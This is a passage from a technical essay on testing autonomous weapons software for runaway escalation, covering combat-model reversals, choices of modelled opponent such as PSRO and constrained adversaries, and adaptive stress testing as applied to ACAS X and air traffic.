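If Red has one more soldier, the ratio is 2.503, just too high for Red to call for help. The ratio then rises because Red is winning the exchange of fire, so Red fights without reinforcements. Blue loses soldiers more slowly and calls for help at step 175. When the 300 reinforcements arrive at step 245, Blue has 554 soldiers against Red's 732. The ratio of 1.32 is below Red's withdrawal threshold, so Red withdraws and loses a battle it would have won with one fewer soldier.

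Attrition alone would not do this, because a difference of one soldier would stay at about one for hundreds of steps. The threshold turns it into a difference of 300, and that affects who crosses the next threshold and when. In a longer battle this can happen repeatedly.

### How common the reversals are

Vinyard, a Marine Corps major, rebuilt the model in Java and made maps that each show who wins at 69,451 combinations of one Blue and one Red parameter. When Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red loses with fewer than about 2,800 and wins with any larger force. When Blue starts with 450, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's starting force rises from 700 to 1,800. A tester who tried a few battles with Blue starting near 900 would not see these reversals.

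The model has 18 parameters, which form nine matching pairs. For each pair Vinyard made 16 maps, moving the other 16 parameters within narrow ranges by a sampling method that spreads a few trials evenly over many dimensions. This took about ten million battles. Of the 144 maps, 78 contained reversals:

| Pair of parameters on the map | Maps with reversals, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Starting forces | 16 |
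| Reinforcement delay | 16 |
| Attrition rates | 15 |
| Size of a reinforcement block | 14 |
| Force ratio that triggers reinforcement | 13 |
| Losses that trigger reinforcement | 3 |
| Number of reinforcement blocks | 1 |
| Force ratio that triggers withdrawal | 0 |
| Losses that trigger withdrawal | 0 |

The prominence of delay is worrying for a simulator of automatic weapons, because every stage has a delay. The two zeros mean that changing the withdrawal thresholds never produced a reversal in these samples, but this is limited reassurance because withdrawal rules decided both battles in the example above. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) studied a different model and found that the jump caused by the defender's withdrawal rule could lead to any of the three behaviours in its title.

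Vinyard also measured the effect of rounding, using a version without withdrawal so the fighting could continue. He ran the same battle in ordinary double precision and with extra digits. After 3,278 steps the two force ratios differed by more than 1, enough to trigger reinforcements in one run but not the other. Each additional digit delayed this divergence by about 224 steps, so following the exact path through the original model's 200,000 steps would take roughly 893 digits. The 875-soldier battle ends long before rounding matters, but a simulator with one-millisecond steps reaches step 3,278 in just over three seconds.

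He is partly reassured by the shadowing lemma, a result in chaos theory. Under the lemma, a computed path stays close to some exact path with a slightly different start, so statistics over many runs could be right even if no single run is. But mathematicians prove the lemma for smooth systems of a special kind, and thresholds introduce jumps. The lemma would also be of limited help to someone whose search results are single sequences.

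Results from so small a model may not apply to large ones. The National Academies observe that simulations sometimes behave much as a simple Lanchester equation would, but call this an artefact of the particular application. The percentages in Vinyard's maps therefore apply only to Dewar's model. The mechanism seems more likely to carry over, because it needs only delayed responses and thresholds. Dewar and colleagues report that larger models can be affected too, and in about 2000, analysts found reversals in the US Army's Vector-in-Command model, looked more closely, and concluded that its code and data were correct.

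### Does the chaos belong to war or to the model?

Military analysts cared about this because they use combat models to choose between weapons and plans. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), the journal version of the RAND study, explains that few modellers claim to predict the outcome of a battle, but many claim their models show which of two options is better. That claim fails if a better-equipped side can do worse for no reason anyone can explain. A tester who compares two versions of Blue's software has the same problem.

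The dispute ran through the 1990s, mostly in *Phalanx*, the bulletin of the military operations research community. One camp blamed the model's decision rules. Commanders in Dewar's model ignore their remaining reserves when deciding whether to withdraw, and Cooper showed in 1994 that the reversals disappear if the commanders count reserves as well as engaged troops. In the example above, Blue would no longer withdraw at step 213 with 300 soldiers three steps away. Huber and Tolk also largely removed the reversals by replacing the fixed thresholds with rules that follow the mission as it develops.

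The other camp thought some of the chaos might be real. *Non-Monotonicity: A Clarification and New Directions* (Allen and Lucas, 1997), a joint article by two analysts who had disagreed in print, points out that reversals tend to appear when a battle is close and a little timely force can decide it, and rarely when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. Real combat may well behave the same way. *Effects of Lethality in Naval Combat Models* (Armstrong, 2003) compared salvo models with continuous Lanchester models and found that the usefulness of the idea that "more is better" varies greatly. A reversal therefore doesn't prove that a simulator has a programming error.

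For automatic weapons, I think Cooper's objection is best put as a question about whose rule it is, and the answer differs for the two sides.

 

Blue's thresholds are written into its software. If that software doesn't account for reserves, the real system won't either, even though a human commander would be unwise to ignore them. Red's thresholds are the tester's guesses, so Cooper's objection applies fully to them.

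### What randomness does

A popular remedy was to make the models random. Louer recalled in 1993 that the Army's Concepts Evaluation Model had shown reversals in 1971, and that varying its inputs and randomising its thresholds had produced sensible trends. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar answered with a case in which random thresholds made the reversals worse. Cooper replied that other constraints in their model had kept the random thresholds from taking effect. Lucas (1997) concluded in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that the result can depend substantially on where and how much randomness an analyst adds.

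Allen and Lucas disagreed partly over definitions, since Allen counted reversals while Lucas also considered their size. In their joint article, they agree that randomness can shrink reversals, but that it takes hundreds of runs per setting to see this. With only ten or twenty runs, chance alone often adds reversals.

Vinyard, whose thesis Lucas supervised, tested the remedy on a large scale. Each of nine types of parameter could be fixed or random, giving 512 possible combinations. He chose 64 of them and ran every point on the starting-force map 1,000 times for each, for a total of about 4.4 billion battles. Random attrition rates helped most, reducing his measure of non-monotonicity by four orders of magnitude on average, but some other combinations increased it by two orders of magnitude.

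Vinyard added noise to the attrition rates with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the square root of their average. For rates of 1/2048 and 1/512, that is about 4.5 and 2.3 times the average. Many draws would then be negative, which means shooting would add soldiers to the other side. His program may have expressed the rates in other units. If it did not, much of the smoothing came from noise that overwhelmed the model.

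### Checks a tester can run

The tester should apply the following checks to every failure the search finds, starting with an exact repeat of the run. If the same inputs and random numbers do not reproduce the run, the other comparisons are not valid.

The next check is to halve the time step, and then halve it again. Delays must stay the same in seconds, and losses per step must shrink in proportion. If Blue's real software decides ten times a second, it should still do so in the simulator at every step size, because that interval is part of Blue's design. A failure that moves or vanishes as the step shrinks probably comes from the simulator.

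Swapping the update order reveals a different fault, as another battle in Dewar's model shows. Blue starts with 400 soldiers and Red with 1,000. At step 219 Blue has 279.5 soldiers, just under its withdrawal threshold of 280, and its 300 reinforcements arrive in the same step. If the program adds them before checking for withdrawal, the battle continues with the sides almost evenly matched. If it checks first, Blue withdraws and Red wins. With steps a tenth as long, Blue drops below 280 shortly before the reinforcements arrive and Red wins in either order, so the continued battle was an artefact. The reversal between 875 and 876 Red soldiers comes from the model's rules. It stays the same when the order is swapped, because Blue withdraws three full steps before its reinforcements are due.

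The tester can check how fragile a failure is by adding small amounts of noise. This means rerunning the sequence 1,000 times, shifting positions, delays and sensor readings by less than anyone could measure, and counting how often the failure returns. A failure that returns in 900 runs is robust, while one that returns in only three may still be possible, but the tester can learn little from its exact sequence. The noise has to stay physically plausible, and given Lucas's warning, the tester should add it to one source at a time, then to all of them, and at several sizes. With 1,000 runs, an estimate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the tester should not try to explain differences smaller than that.

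Hard thresholds need different treatment on each side. In Red's policy and the simulated environment, the tester can replace a sudden switch with a gradual one, for example by having the chance of a response rise from 0 to 1 as a threat score goes from 0.4 to 0.6. If the failure then disappears, it depended on a hard threshold that the tester invented. Softening a threshold in Blue's software is useful only for diagnosis. If that removes the failure, the tester has found a fault in Blue and perhaps a way to repair it.

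The check that takes the most work is to rerun the sequence in a second simulator, preferably one that another team wrote from the same specification with a different method, such as event-driven timing instead of fixed steps. Davis and Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon seldom verified its combat models well, and wanted it to sponsor comparisons between models. Vinyard did something similar when he rewrote Dewar's model in Java. His version reproduced the reversals, so a slip in RAND's original code is unlikely to have caused them. But he copied the decision rules exactly, so the agreement could not show whether those rules were realistic. Likewise, agreement between two simulators that use the same model of Red cannot show whether that model is realistic.

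## Choosing the modelled opponent

The modelled opponent can determine what a search finds, even when Blue's software stays the same. A tester can script the opponent, copy Blue, fit a policy to observed behaviour, train a best response to Blue, or build a set of opponents by repeating that training.

### Single opponents

Analysts write a script by turning Red's doctrine (the principles by which its forces fight) and any intelligence about its equipment into rules such as "if Blue's alert level rises by two, match it within five seconds". A script takes little computing power to run, and anyone can read it and object to a line. Testers can use it to check whether Blue's rules clash with the way Red's forces officially operate. However, doctrine is written for people, so it probably doesn't cover what Red's software does when two contradictory reports arrive a tenth of a second apart. The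 tester has to invent such details, and the script will contain none of the real software's bugs.

Using a copy of Blue as Red requires no information about Red. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, put identical collision avoidance systems on every aircraft when they tested a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Those systems exchange messages so that two aircraft don't both climb or both descend. A tester modelling enemies would have to remove that link. Testing against a copy shows whether Blue's rule is dangerous when both sides follow it, but misses failures caused by differences between the two sides' rules. In the earlier threshold example, both sides doubled any move larger than 3, so a move of size 3 got no reply. If Red instead doubles any move larger than 2, it answers that move with 6, Blue answers with 12, and the moves keep doubling.

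If Blue's owner has recorded Red's systems on patrols and exercises, the tester can fit a policy to the records, for example by estimating how often and how quickly Red reacts to each kind of approach. This can capture habits that are not in any doctrine. But the records contain Red's actions without its sensor data, so the tester has to guess the policy's inputs. *RevengeBench* (2026) concerns the related problem of reverse engineering a coded policy through behavioural experiments. Experimenting on the real Red would mean provoking it, a risk that simulation is meant to avoid.

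A more basic gap in peacetime records is that they contain no information about a wartime mode that Red has never switched on. Suppose Red held its fire in all 200 recorded approaches. At 95 percent confidence, its true rate of firing could still be as high as about 1.5 percent per approach, and that limit holds only if Red keeps running the same software in the same mode.

To find a best response, the tester keeps Blue's software fixed, gives Red a score that represents its aims, and trains Red by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by that score. This can reveal what a capable enemy could do to Blue, including tactics no analyst has thought of, but it assumes that Red can practise against Blue's software, which a real enemy probably can't. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training often takes millions or billions of simulated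 games. If one engagement takes a second, a million take about 12 days on one machine and a billion take about 32 years. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) adds that exact best responses are rarely tractable, so if the trained Red is weak, the training may simply have fallen short.

A trained policy may also work well only with the exact partner or opponent it practised with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a laser tag game between two agents with a limited view. They trained several pairs that differed only in the random numbers used, then swapped partners. The swapped pairs scored 34 percent less in total on the smallest map and 72 percent less on the largest. Swapping made almost no difference in an apple-collecting game, where the agents had little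 need to react to each other. The problem is therefore likely to be worst where the two sides' reactions to each other matter, as they do in a search for interaction failures.

### A set of opponents

Lanctot and colleagues proposed training each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones, a procedure they call policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The "oracle" is whatever method finds the best response.

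A small invented game shows how it works. Each side picks one of four rules. Fast fires at the first sign of an attack, Feint makes false moves to draw fire, Patient waits for confirmation, and Reflex goes one level above every move the other side makes. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The table gives the score of the rule on the left:

| | Against Fast | Against Feint | Against Patient | Against Reflex |
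|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feint | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Patient | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reflex | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Feint beats Fast because Fast wastes its shots, Patient beats Feint because it ignores false moves, and Fast beats Patient because it shoots first. Reflex loses to all three. Both sides have the same options, so one list of policies is enough:

1. Start the list with one policy, here Fast.
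2. Simulate every pairing on the list and record the average scores.
3. Use these scores to compute a mixture, meaning how often a side should play each policy on the list.
4. Find the best response to that mixture from among all possible policies.
5. Add it to the list and go back to step 2.

In the first round, the mixture is all Fast, and the best response is Feint. In the second round, Feint scores higher than Fast whether the other side plays Fast or Feint, so the mixture is all Feint, and the best response is Patient. In the third round, Fast, Feint and Patient each beat one of the other two and lose to the other, so the mixture is a third of each. Against this mixture, those three policies average 0 and Reflex averages −1. No policy averages above 0, so the procedure stops. It has reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

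If each new policy were trained only against the latest one, training would cycle from Fast to Feint to Patient and back to Fast forever. Training against the mixture prevents this. If step 3 computes a Nash equilibrium and step 4 computes exact best responses, the procedure is the older double oracle algorithm. PSRO allows other ways of computing the mixture and uses deep reinforcement learning to approximate the best response. In laser tag, a faster parallel version reduced the loss caused by swapping partners from 34 to 5.5 percent on the smallest map and from 72 to 15 percent on the largest.

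A tester who wants several competent and different Reds can take them from the finished list. But Reflex never makes the list, because it never wins, and Reflex is essentially the rule that caused the escalation in the faulty-sensor example. A tester who used only the list would therefore leave out an opponent that causes the failure under investigation.

### What later work has changed

Much of the later work changes which mixture a new policy trains against, or what the training rewards. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) reports ample evidence that training against the Nash mixture is not always the best way to find new strategies. Some versions therefore give a new policy a bonus for differing from those already on the list. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes several. In the example, a large enough bonus would add Reflex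 to the list. Other changes, such as the parallel training that *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes, save computing time.

The example is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but in a flash war both sides may lose. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO's theoretical guarantees with Nash mixtures don't hold beyond two-player zero-sum games. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) extends the method to other games by using a joint mixture, which assigns probabilities to pairs of policies instead of mixing each side's policies separately. A tester who uses a joint mixture should explain what would coordinate two enemies' choices.

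Hennes and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each best response as readable code. They tested the policies in matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs. Their best all-round version averaged a score of about 160, while a standard neural-network version of PSRO averaged −109. A language model that predicted the opponent's next throw averaged 193 but lost more heavily to its worst opponent. The experiments covered only rock-paper-scissors and a small poker game, both zero-sum. Readable code would still be valuable for a modelled Red, because an analyst could point out an implausible line and have the tester remove it.

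### Winning and causing failure are different aims

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest of simulated dogfights to see whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation and the adversary agents, and the contestants' agents trained to defeat adversary aircraft. Winning was a sensible aim for testing how well AI could fly. It suits a search for runaway sequences less well, because a Red trained to win will avoid any sequence that would make it lose, while a Red trained to cause failure will sacrifice its own forces to produce one.

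In the alert ladder, these two opponents produce opposite results. When both sides raised the level with probability 0.2, the chance of sustained fire was 1 in 341. If Red instead puts avoiding sustained fire first, it lowers the level at its first decision, and the chance is zero. If Red wants to cause sustained fire, it raises the level every time. Because Red decides at level 1, the level can then never return to 0, and the run is certain to end in sustained fire. Blue's software is the same in all three cases, so the zero does not show that Blue is safe, and the certainty shows only that an opponent set on causing sustained fire can do so.

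Lee and colleagues illustrate the second problem with everyday driving, where an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino observe that testers have to limit an adversary's power to get realistic failures, and often do so with a handpicked rule.

### Limiting Red to plausible actions

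One remedy is to let Red seek failure but restrict how it does so. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, write the restrictions in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time. In one of their driving tests, the adversary is the car in front, which tries to make the following car come too close but must always keep its own speed between a minimum and the speed limit.

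The restrictions are ranked. If the adversary obeys all of them, its reward is the margin by which the system under test violates its own requirement. If the adversary breaks any, it instead receives one penalty for the highest-ranked restriction it broke and another for each restriction ranked below that one. With three restrictions, the adversary receives three penalties for breaking the top one and one for breaking only the lowest. Each penalty is as large as the largest possible margin, so causing a failure never makes up for breaking a restriction.

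For Red, the top restriction could be that it never reacts before its sensors could have detected something. The second could be that it rises by at most two levels at a time, and the third that it stands down after a minute of calm. An adversary under restrictions like these can still cause failures. In another of the driving tests, the adversary had to obey the speed limit and couldn't run a red light. After training, it crossed a junction legally on yellow and led the car behind it to enter on red in 64 percent of runs.

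Even with this remedy, Red still picks its actions because they lead to failure, so each action may be plausible while the whole sequence is not. A driver, for example, may brake once for no reason but is unlikely to do it ten times in a row.

Retraining the adversary for every new version of Blue would be slow, so Qin and colleagues worked out when an old adversary will still make the new version fail. Roughly, it will if the behaviour of the old and new simulated systems always differs by less than the margin of the original failure. For example, suppose Blue must stay at or below level 3 and the adversary drove it to level 5, a margin of 2. If the new system's levels never differ from the old one's by more than 1, the new Blue reaches at least level 4 and fails too. This guarantee is hard to use when rules have thresholds. In Dewar's combat model, adding one soldier reversed the outcome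 of a battle, and a tiny change to Blue's software may likewise produce a large change in behaviour.

Qin and colleagues trained a pursuer on a 4×4 grid against an evader that moved two cells at a time, and it caught the evader from 68 percent of starting positions. It did at least as well when the evader moved one, three or four cells at a time, but it transferred poorly to a 10×10 grid, where its success rate fell to 9 percent. Qin and colleagues still count this as a success because a pursuer moving at random managed only 0.3 percent. But a tester who reused an old adversary and saw Blue's failure rate drop from 68 to 9 percent might wrongly conclude that Blue had improved.

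### Giving Red its own aims, or only a few settings

A second remedy is to train Red for its own aims, then fix its policy and let the search vary only disturbances. The aircraft tests by Lee and colleagues worked partly this way. The search set how the simulated pilots flew before they received any advice. Pilots followed advice after a fixed delay, and once a pilot was responding, the search could no longer set that aircraft's climb or descent. A failure found with Red's policy fixed is easier to interpret, because neither side was trying to cause it.

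The tester has to put numbers on Red's aims, which is difficult. Suppose the alert ladder is at level 3 and Red is considering a raise. If Red raises, Blue will back down with probability 0.8, in which case Red gains v, or raise to sustained fire with probability 0.2, in which case Red loses c. If nothing after Blue's decision matters to Red and standing down is worth 0, Red should raise whenever 0.8v > 0.2c, or c < 4v. A tester who sets c at 3v gets a Red that raises, and one who sets it at 5v gets a Red that stands down, but few intelligence services could tell these two Reds apart.

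The third remedy avoids training. The tester writes a simple rule for Red with a few understandable settings, such as how strong a signal must be before Red responds, how long Red waits, and how large its response is. Five thresholds, six delays and three response sizes make 90 versions of Red. At 1,000 one-second runs each, testing them all takes about 25 hours on one machine. The tester might find that escalation occurs only when Red responds within two seconds and its response is larger than Blue's action. An intelligence analyst can comment on that much more easily than on a neural network. The method misses behaviour that the settings don't cover, such as Red remembering earlier incidents or deliberately deceiving Blue.

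The few-settings version seems the best place to start, because it doesn't require the tester to know Red's aims and its results are easy to challenge. A Red with its own aims can then show whether a sensible opponent would choose the dangerous settings. The failure-seeking Red is useful as a final check. If it can't produce a runaway sequence after careful training, even under loose restrictions, that is better evidence for Blue than many quiet runs against a Red that avoids war.

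### Why likelihood is the weak point

AST scores more likely disturbances higher, so it needs a probability for everything it may vary. Engineers can measure how often a sensor fails or a message arrives late. If the search may also vary Red's actions, those actions need probabilities too.

Civil aviation has unusually good data on how the other side behaves. In *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) used nine months of data from more than 120 radar sensors across the United States. The data covered about 21 million flight hours by aircraft with individual transponder codes and 2.9 million by aircraft using the general code for visual flight. From the close encounters between these aircraft, they estimated how likely each starting situation was and how likely each aircraft was to change its turn or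 climb rate from one second to the next. Lee and colleagues took the starting positions and the pilots' intended manoeuvres from this model.

Even so, the model has limits that would matter far more for a weapons system. It describes how aircraft fly before a collision avoidance system intervenes, but Kochenderfer and colleagues could not remove the effects of TCAS from the recordings. They filtered out encounters that might be military exercises and warn against applying the model to unmanned aircraft without special care. They built it partly because the airspace had changed since earlier models. Researchers have kept updating such models, and Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* describes a later one based on more than 500,000 flight hours.

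A tester can't measure how likely an adversary's wartime software is to take each action, because most of the relevant situations have never occurred and the adversary can change the software at any time. The probabilities assigned to the actions of Red, the adversary, are therefore judgements, and they can determine which failure the search ranks as most likely. Suppose one path to failure requires a late message, with a measured probability of 0.01, and an unusually fast response from Red. Another requires two late messages and a normal response. If the tester gives the fast response a probability of 0.1, the first path has a probability of 0.001 and the second 0.00009. If the tester gives it 0.001 instead, the first path falls to 0.00001 and the second rises to about 0.0001, so the second now ranks as more likely. If a path includes four such responses and the tester overestimates the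 probability of each by a factor of 10, the estimate for the whole path is 10,000 times too high.

Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily mistake the tiny likelihood of a single failure path for proof that a system is exceptionally safe. The risk is greater when part of the number is a guess, so the tester should report the likelihood of the measured disturbances separately from the likelihood assumed for Red's actions. The tester should also state who chose the assumed values, what evidence they had, and what range they considered reasonable. If another path becomes the most likely somewhere within that range, the tester should report both paths.

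## Running the search with both sides reacting

Once a tester has a simulator and a model of Red, AST can search for disturbances that lead to a runaway exchange. Moving from cooperating aircraft to opponents leaves the algorithm almost unchanged but requires changes to several of its inputs.

### What the search maximises

A simulated run is a series of steps. At step t the simulator is in state s_t, and a disturbance x_t occurs with probability p(x_t | s_t). The probability of the whole path is the product of these step probabilities, and AST looks for the path that

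maximises p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × ... × p(x_T | s_T), provided the run ends in failure.

Lee and colleagues turn this into reinforcement learning. A learner picks the disturbances and collects a reward with three parts:

- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step while the run continues
- a fixed bonus R if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d measures how far it was from failing

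Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing path with the highest total is also the most probable. The distance d guides the learner before it has found any failure. For example, two aircraft that pass 600 feet apart come closer to colliding than two that pass 6,000 feet apart, so the learner can build on the disturbances that led to the closer pass.

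The bonus must outweigh the improbability of failing. To see why, suppose each side in the alert ladder raises the level with probability 0.2, and let d be the number of levels between the highest level reached and level 5.

| Path from level 1 | Sum of logs | d | Total if R = 0 | Total if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lowers at once | −0.22 | 4 | −4.22 | −4.22 |
| Up to level 4, then down to 0 | −5.72 | 1 | −6.72 | −6.72 |
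| Four raises in a row | −6.44 | none | −6.44 | 3.56 |
| A raise, a drop, then four raises | −8.27 | none | −8.27 | 1.73 |

With no bonus, the search would settle on the calm run in the first row. With a bonus of 10, it ranks the most direct route to sustained fire highest. On the ladder, both sides decide at random, so the search picks both sides' decisions. In a real test, Blue's software makes its own decisions, and the search controls only the disturbances.

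Other versions of the reward enforce this order differently. The general form in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) gives every run without a failure a reward of minus infinity, so the learner cannot tell a near miss from a quiet run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a failure a reward of zero and penalizes every other finished run by a large constant plus a weighted distance. In its example of a controller that balances a pole on a cart, the constant is 10,000 and the weight is 1,000.

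### Steering a closed program through its random numbers

Blue's software may arrive as a compiled program that hides its internal state. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied the ACAS X prototype in this form. A search cannot save such a program's state partway through a run and restore it later, which most tree searches need to do.

Lee and colleagues get around this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A pseudorandom number generator produces a fixed series of numbers from a starting value, the seed. If every chance event in the simulator comes from this generator, choosing a seed for each step determines the disturbance in that step. The simulator has to support only three commands: reset, advance one step with a given seed, and report whether the run has ended. After each step it returns the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the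 distance from failure. To return to an earlier point, the search resets the simulator and replays the same seeds.

The seed can be a list of integers, so Blue's sensors, Red's policy and the message delays can each have their own random number stream, which the frozen-opponent replay test requires.

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot make a sensor error slightly larger to test whether that helps. It can only draw another seed. It also draws seeds uniformly, so each new draw produces rare disturbances only as often as ordinary simulation would. A sensor fault with a probability of one in a million per step has at most a 10 percent chance of appearing in 2,000 runs of 50 steps. The method is therefore better at finding rare combinations of fairly ordinary disturbances than at finding a single very rare one. A tester who cares about the very rare disturbance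 can make the simulator draw it more often, while still using its true probability in the reward.

### The tree search, step by step

The learner in these experiments is Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm known for its success in computer Go. It stores a tree in which the root is the start of the run, each branch is a seed, and each node is the sequence of seeds that leads to it. For every branch it keeps a count n of how often it has tried that seed and an average Q of the reward that followed. One iteration works like this:

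1. Reset the simulator and start at the root.
2. At a node with N visits, count the seeds already tried there. If there are fewer than k·N^α, draw a new one. Otherwise take the seed with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n).
3. Advance the simulator one step with that seed. Repeat from step 2 until the run reaches a node that is not yet in the tree.
4. Add that node.
5. From there, draw seeds at random until the run ends.
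6. Update n and Q for every branch the run used within the tree.
7. If the run's total reward is the highest so far, save its full list of seeds.

After the last iteration, the algorithm returns the saved list. Step 7 matters because the failure in the best run often comes from the random part in step 5, which the tree does not store.

The limit in step 2 makes the search return to seeds it has already tried. Without it, the search could draw a new seed on every visit and never identify the promising openings. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, so after 2,000 visits the root has about 320 seeds, each tried about six times on average. The square-root term makes a seed that scored badly by chance in its first few tries more likely to be tried again. With c at 100 and 2,000 visits, it adds 276 points to a seed tried once and 39 points to a seed tried 50 times.

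A neural network trained by reinforcement learning can also run the search. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues (2022) used one to stress-test a version of ACAS X for small drones, and report in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* that it did significantly better than tree search.

### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each. Both aircraft carried the same ACAS X prototype and exchanged coordination messages. Each search began from a fixed starting position and varied only the pilots' own manoeuvres. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of the 100 encounters.

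Several of these failures depended on the pilots' reaction time, which the simulator set at five seconds for the first piece of advice and three seconds for any change. In one encounter the system told aircraft 1 to climb. During the five seconds before its pilot reacted, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so aircraft 1 began its climb from below the other aircraft and flew towards it. The system then reversed its advice, but the pilot's delay left too little time, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the run. They had also been turning towards each other, which shortened the time available. Lee and colleagues note that a single cause rarely explained a failure.

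A weapons system could fail in the same way without a pilot. If a manoeuvre meant to move Blue away from Red starts a few seconds late, it may move Blue towards Red instead, and Red's sensors will then correctly detect an approach.

For encounters between three aircraft, Lee and colleagues placed the aircraft on a circle, flying towards its centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds. They searched 100 such encounters with 1,000 iterations each and found 25 near collisions. Coordination messages caused some of them. The systems coordinate climbs and descents in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while the others fly around it. In these encounters all three received conflicting messages, so all three followed the same vertical rate and kept flying towards each other. The development team already knew of the problem and was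 working on it.

Given equal computing time on a laptop, the tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while plain random sampling found none at any of the time limits tried. The figures of 18 and 25 percent describe the search and can't be used to estimate how often aircraft nearly collide, because the starting positions were chosen to make trouble likely and the search then looked for the worst outcome.

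### Several adversaries at once

A real engagement may involve many units on each side. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended AST to this case, again in civil aviation. In the simulation, 30 airliners fly along two routes that cross. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft can slow down, speed up or keep its speed, but it cannot leave its route. One, two or five of the aircraft are adversaries, which learn to get close to other aircraft, and the rest run a neural network trained to keep them apart. An adversary receives a full reward when its nearest neighbour is within three nautical miles and a partial reward when the distance is between three and ten.

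Guo and colleagues counted how many aircraft per run came into conflict with another, averaged over 200 runs, and compared trained adversaries with ones that acted at random:

| Adversaries | All conflicts, trained | All conflicts, random | Between two tested aircraft, trained | Between two tested aircraft, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
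| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Training helped a lot with one or two adversaries and hardly at all with five, perhaps because five aircraft changing speed at random cause enough trouble alone. The last two columns are the most relevant to weapons, since they count conflicts in which no adversary took part. An adversary can apparently push two of the tested aircraft into conflict with each other, just as Red's manoeuvres might make two Blue drones clash. But the evidence is weak because the numbers are small, the effect reverses with five adversaries, and Guo and colleagues give no figure for the same traffic without any adversary.

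They also looked for failures without an adversary by varying the aircraft's minimum and maximum allowed speeds. The worst combination put 5.40 aircraft per run into conflict, even though every aircraft was running the software meant to prevent this. A tester should therefore search over the starting conditions and settings of an engagement as well as what happens during it.

Their reward has no term for probability, so the method does not look for the most likely failure, even though it shares AST's name. An adversary gets the same reward for ten strange changes of speed as for one, provided both bring it equally close to another aircraft.

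### Splitting a scene into pairs

In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) kept the probabilities and tried to make the problem smaller. In their simulation, a self-driving car turns left at a T-junction while four other cars approach. At each time step, another car can brake or accelerate unexpectedly, switch its turn signal, or change whether it will turn. Larger changes of speed have a probability of 0.001 per step, and moderate ones have a probability of 0.01.

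Their method works backwards from the collisions to calculate v(s), the probability of ending in a collision from state s. It then draws each disturbance with probability

p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s),

where s′ is the state the disturbance leads to. On the alert ladder, Blue normally raises the level with probability 0.2 at level 2. The chance of sustained fire is 5/341 from level 2 and 21/341 from level 3, so the formula increases the probability of a raise to 0.2 × 21/5, or 0.84. Runs drawn in this way all end in failure, and each failing path appears in proportion to its true share of all failures. Ordinary AST returns only the single most likely path.

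Calculating v is difficult because each car has 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 and five have about 590 trillion. Corso and colleagues therefore solved four smaller problems, each with the self-driving car and one other. A neural network then learned how much weight to give each of the four solutions in each situation, and added its own estimate from simulations of the full scene. With this method, 22 percent of runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.11 percent under ordinary random sampling. Drawing all disturbances with equal probability produced collisions in 3.3 percent of runs, but through far less likely disturbances.

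For weapons, the saving could be large. Five Blue drones and five Red ones make 25 opposing pairs, a manageable number of small problems. But Corso and colleagues let only one car depart from normal behaviour in each time step, which cut the number of combinations from 2,401 to 28. That rule would exclude a cloud that blinds Blue's and Red's sensors at the same moment. Looking only at pairs can also miss an instability that needs three sides, as in the example with Richardson's equations. The estimated chance of failure would then be zero in every small problem, and only the network's own estimate could show the danger.

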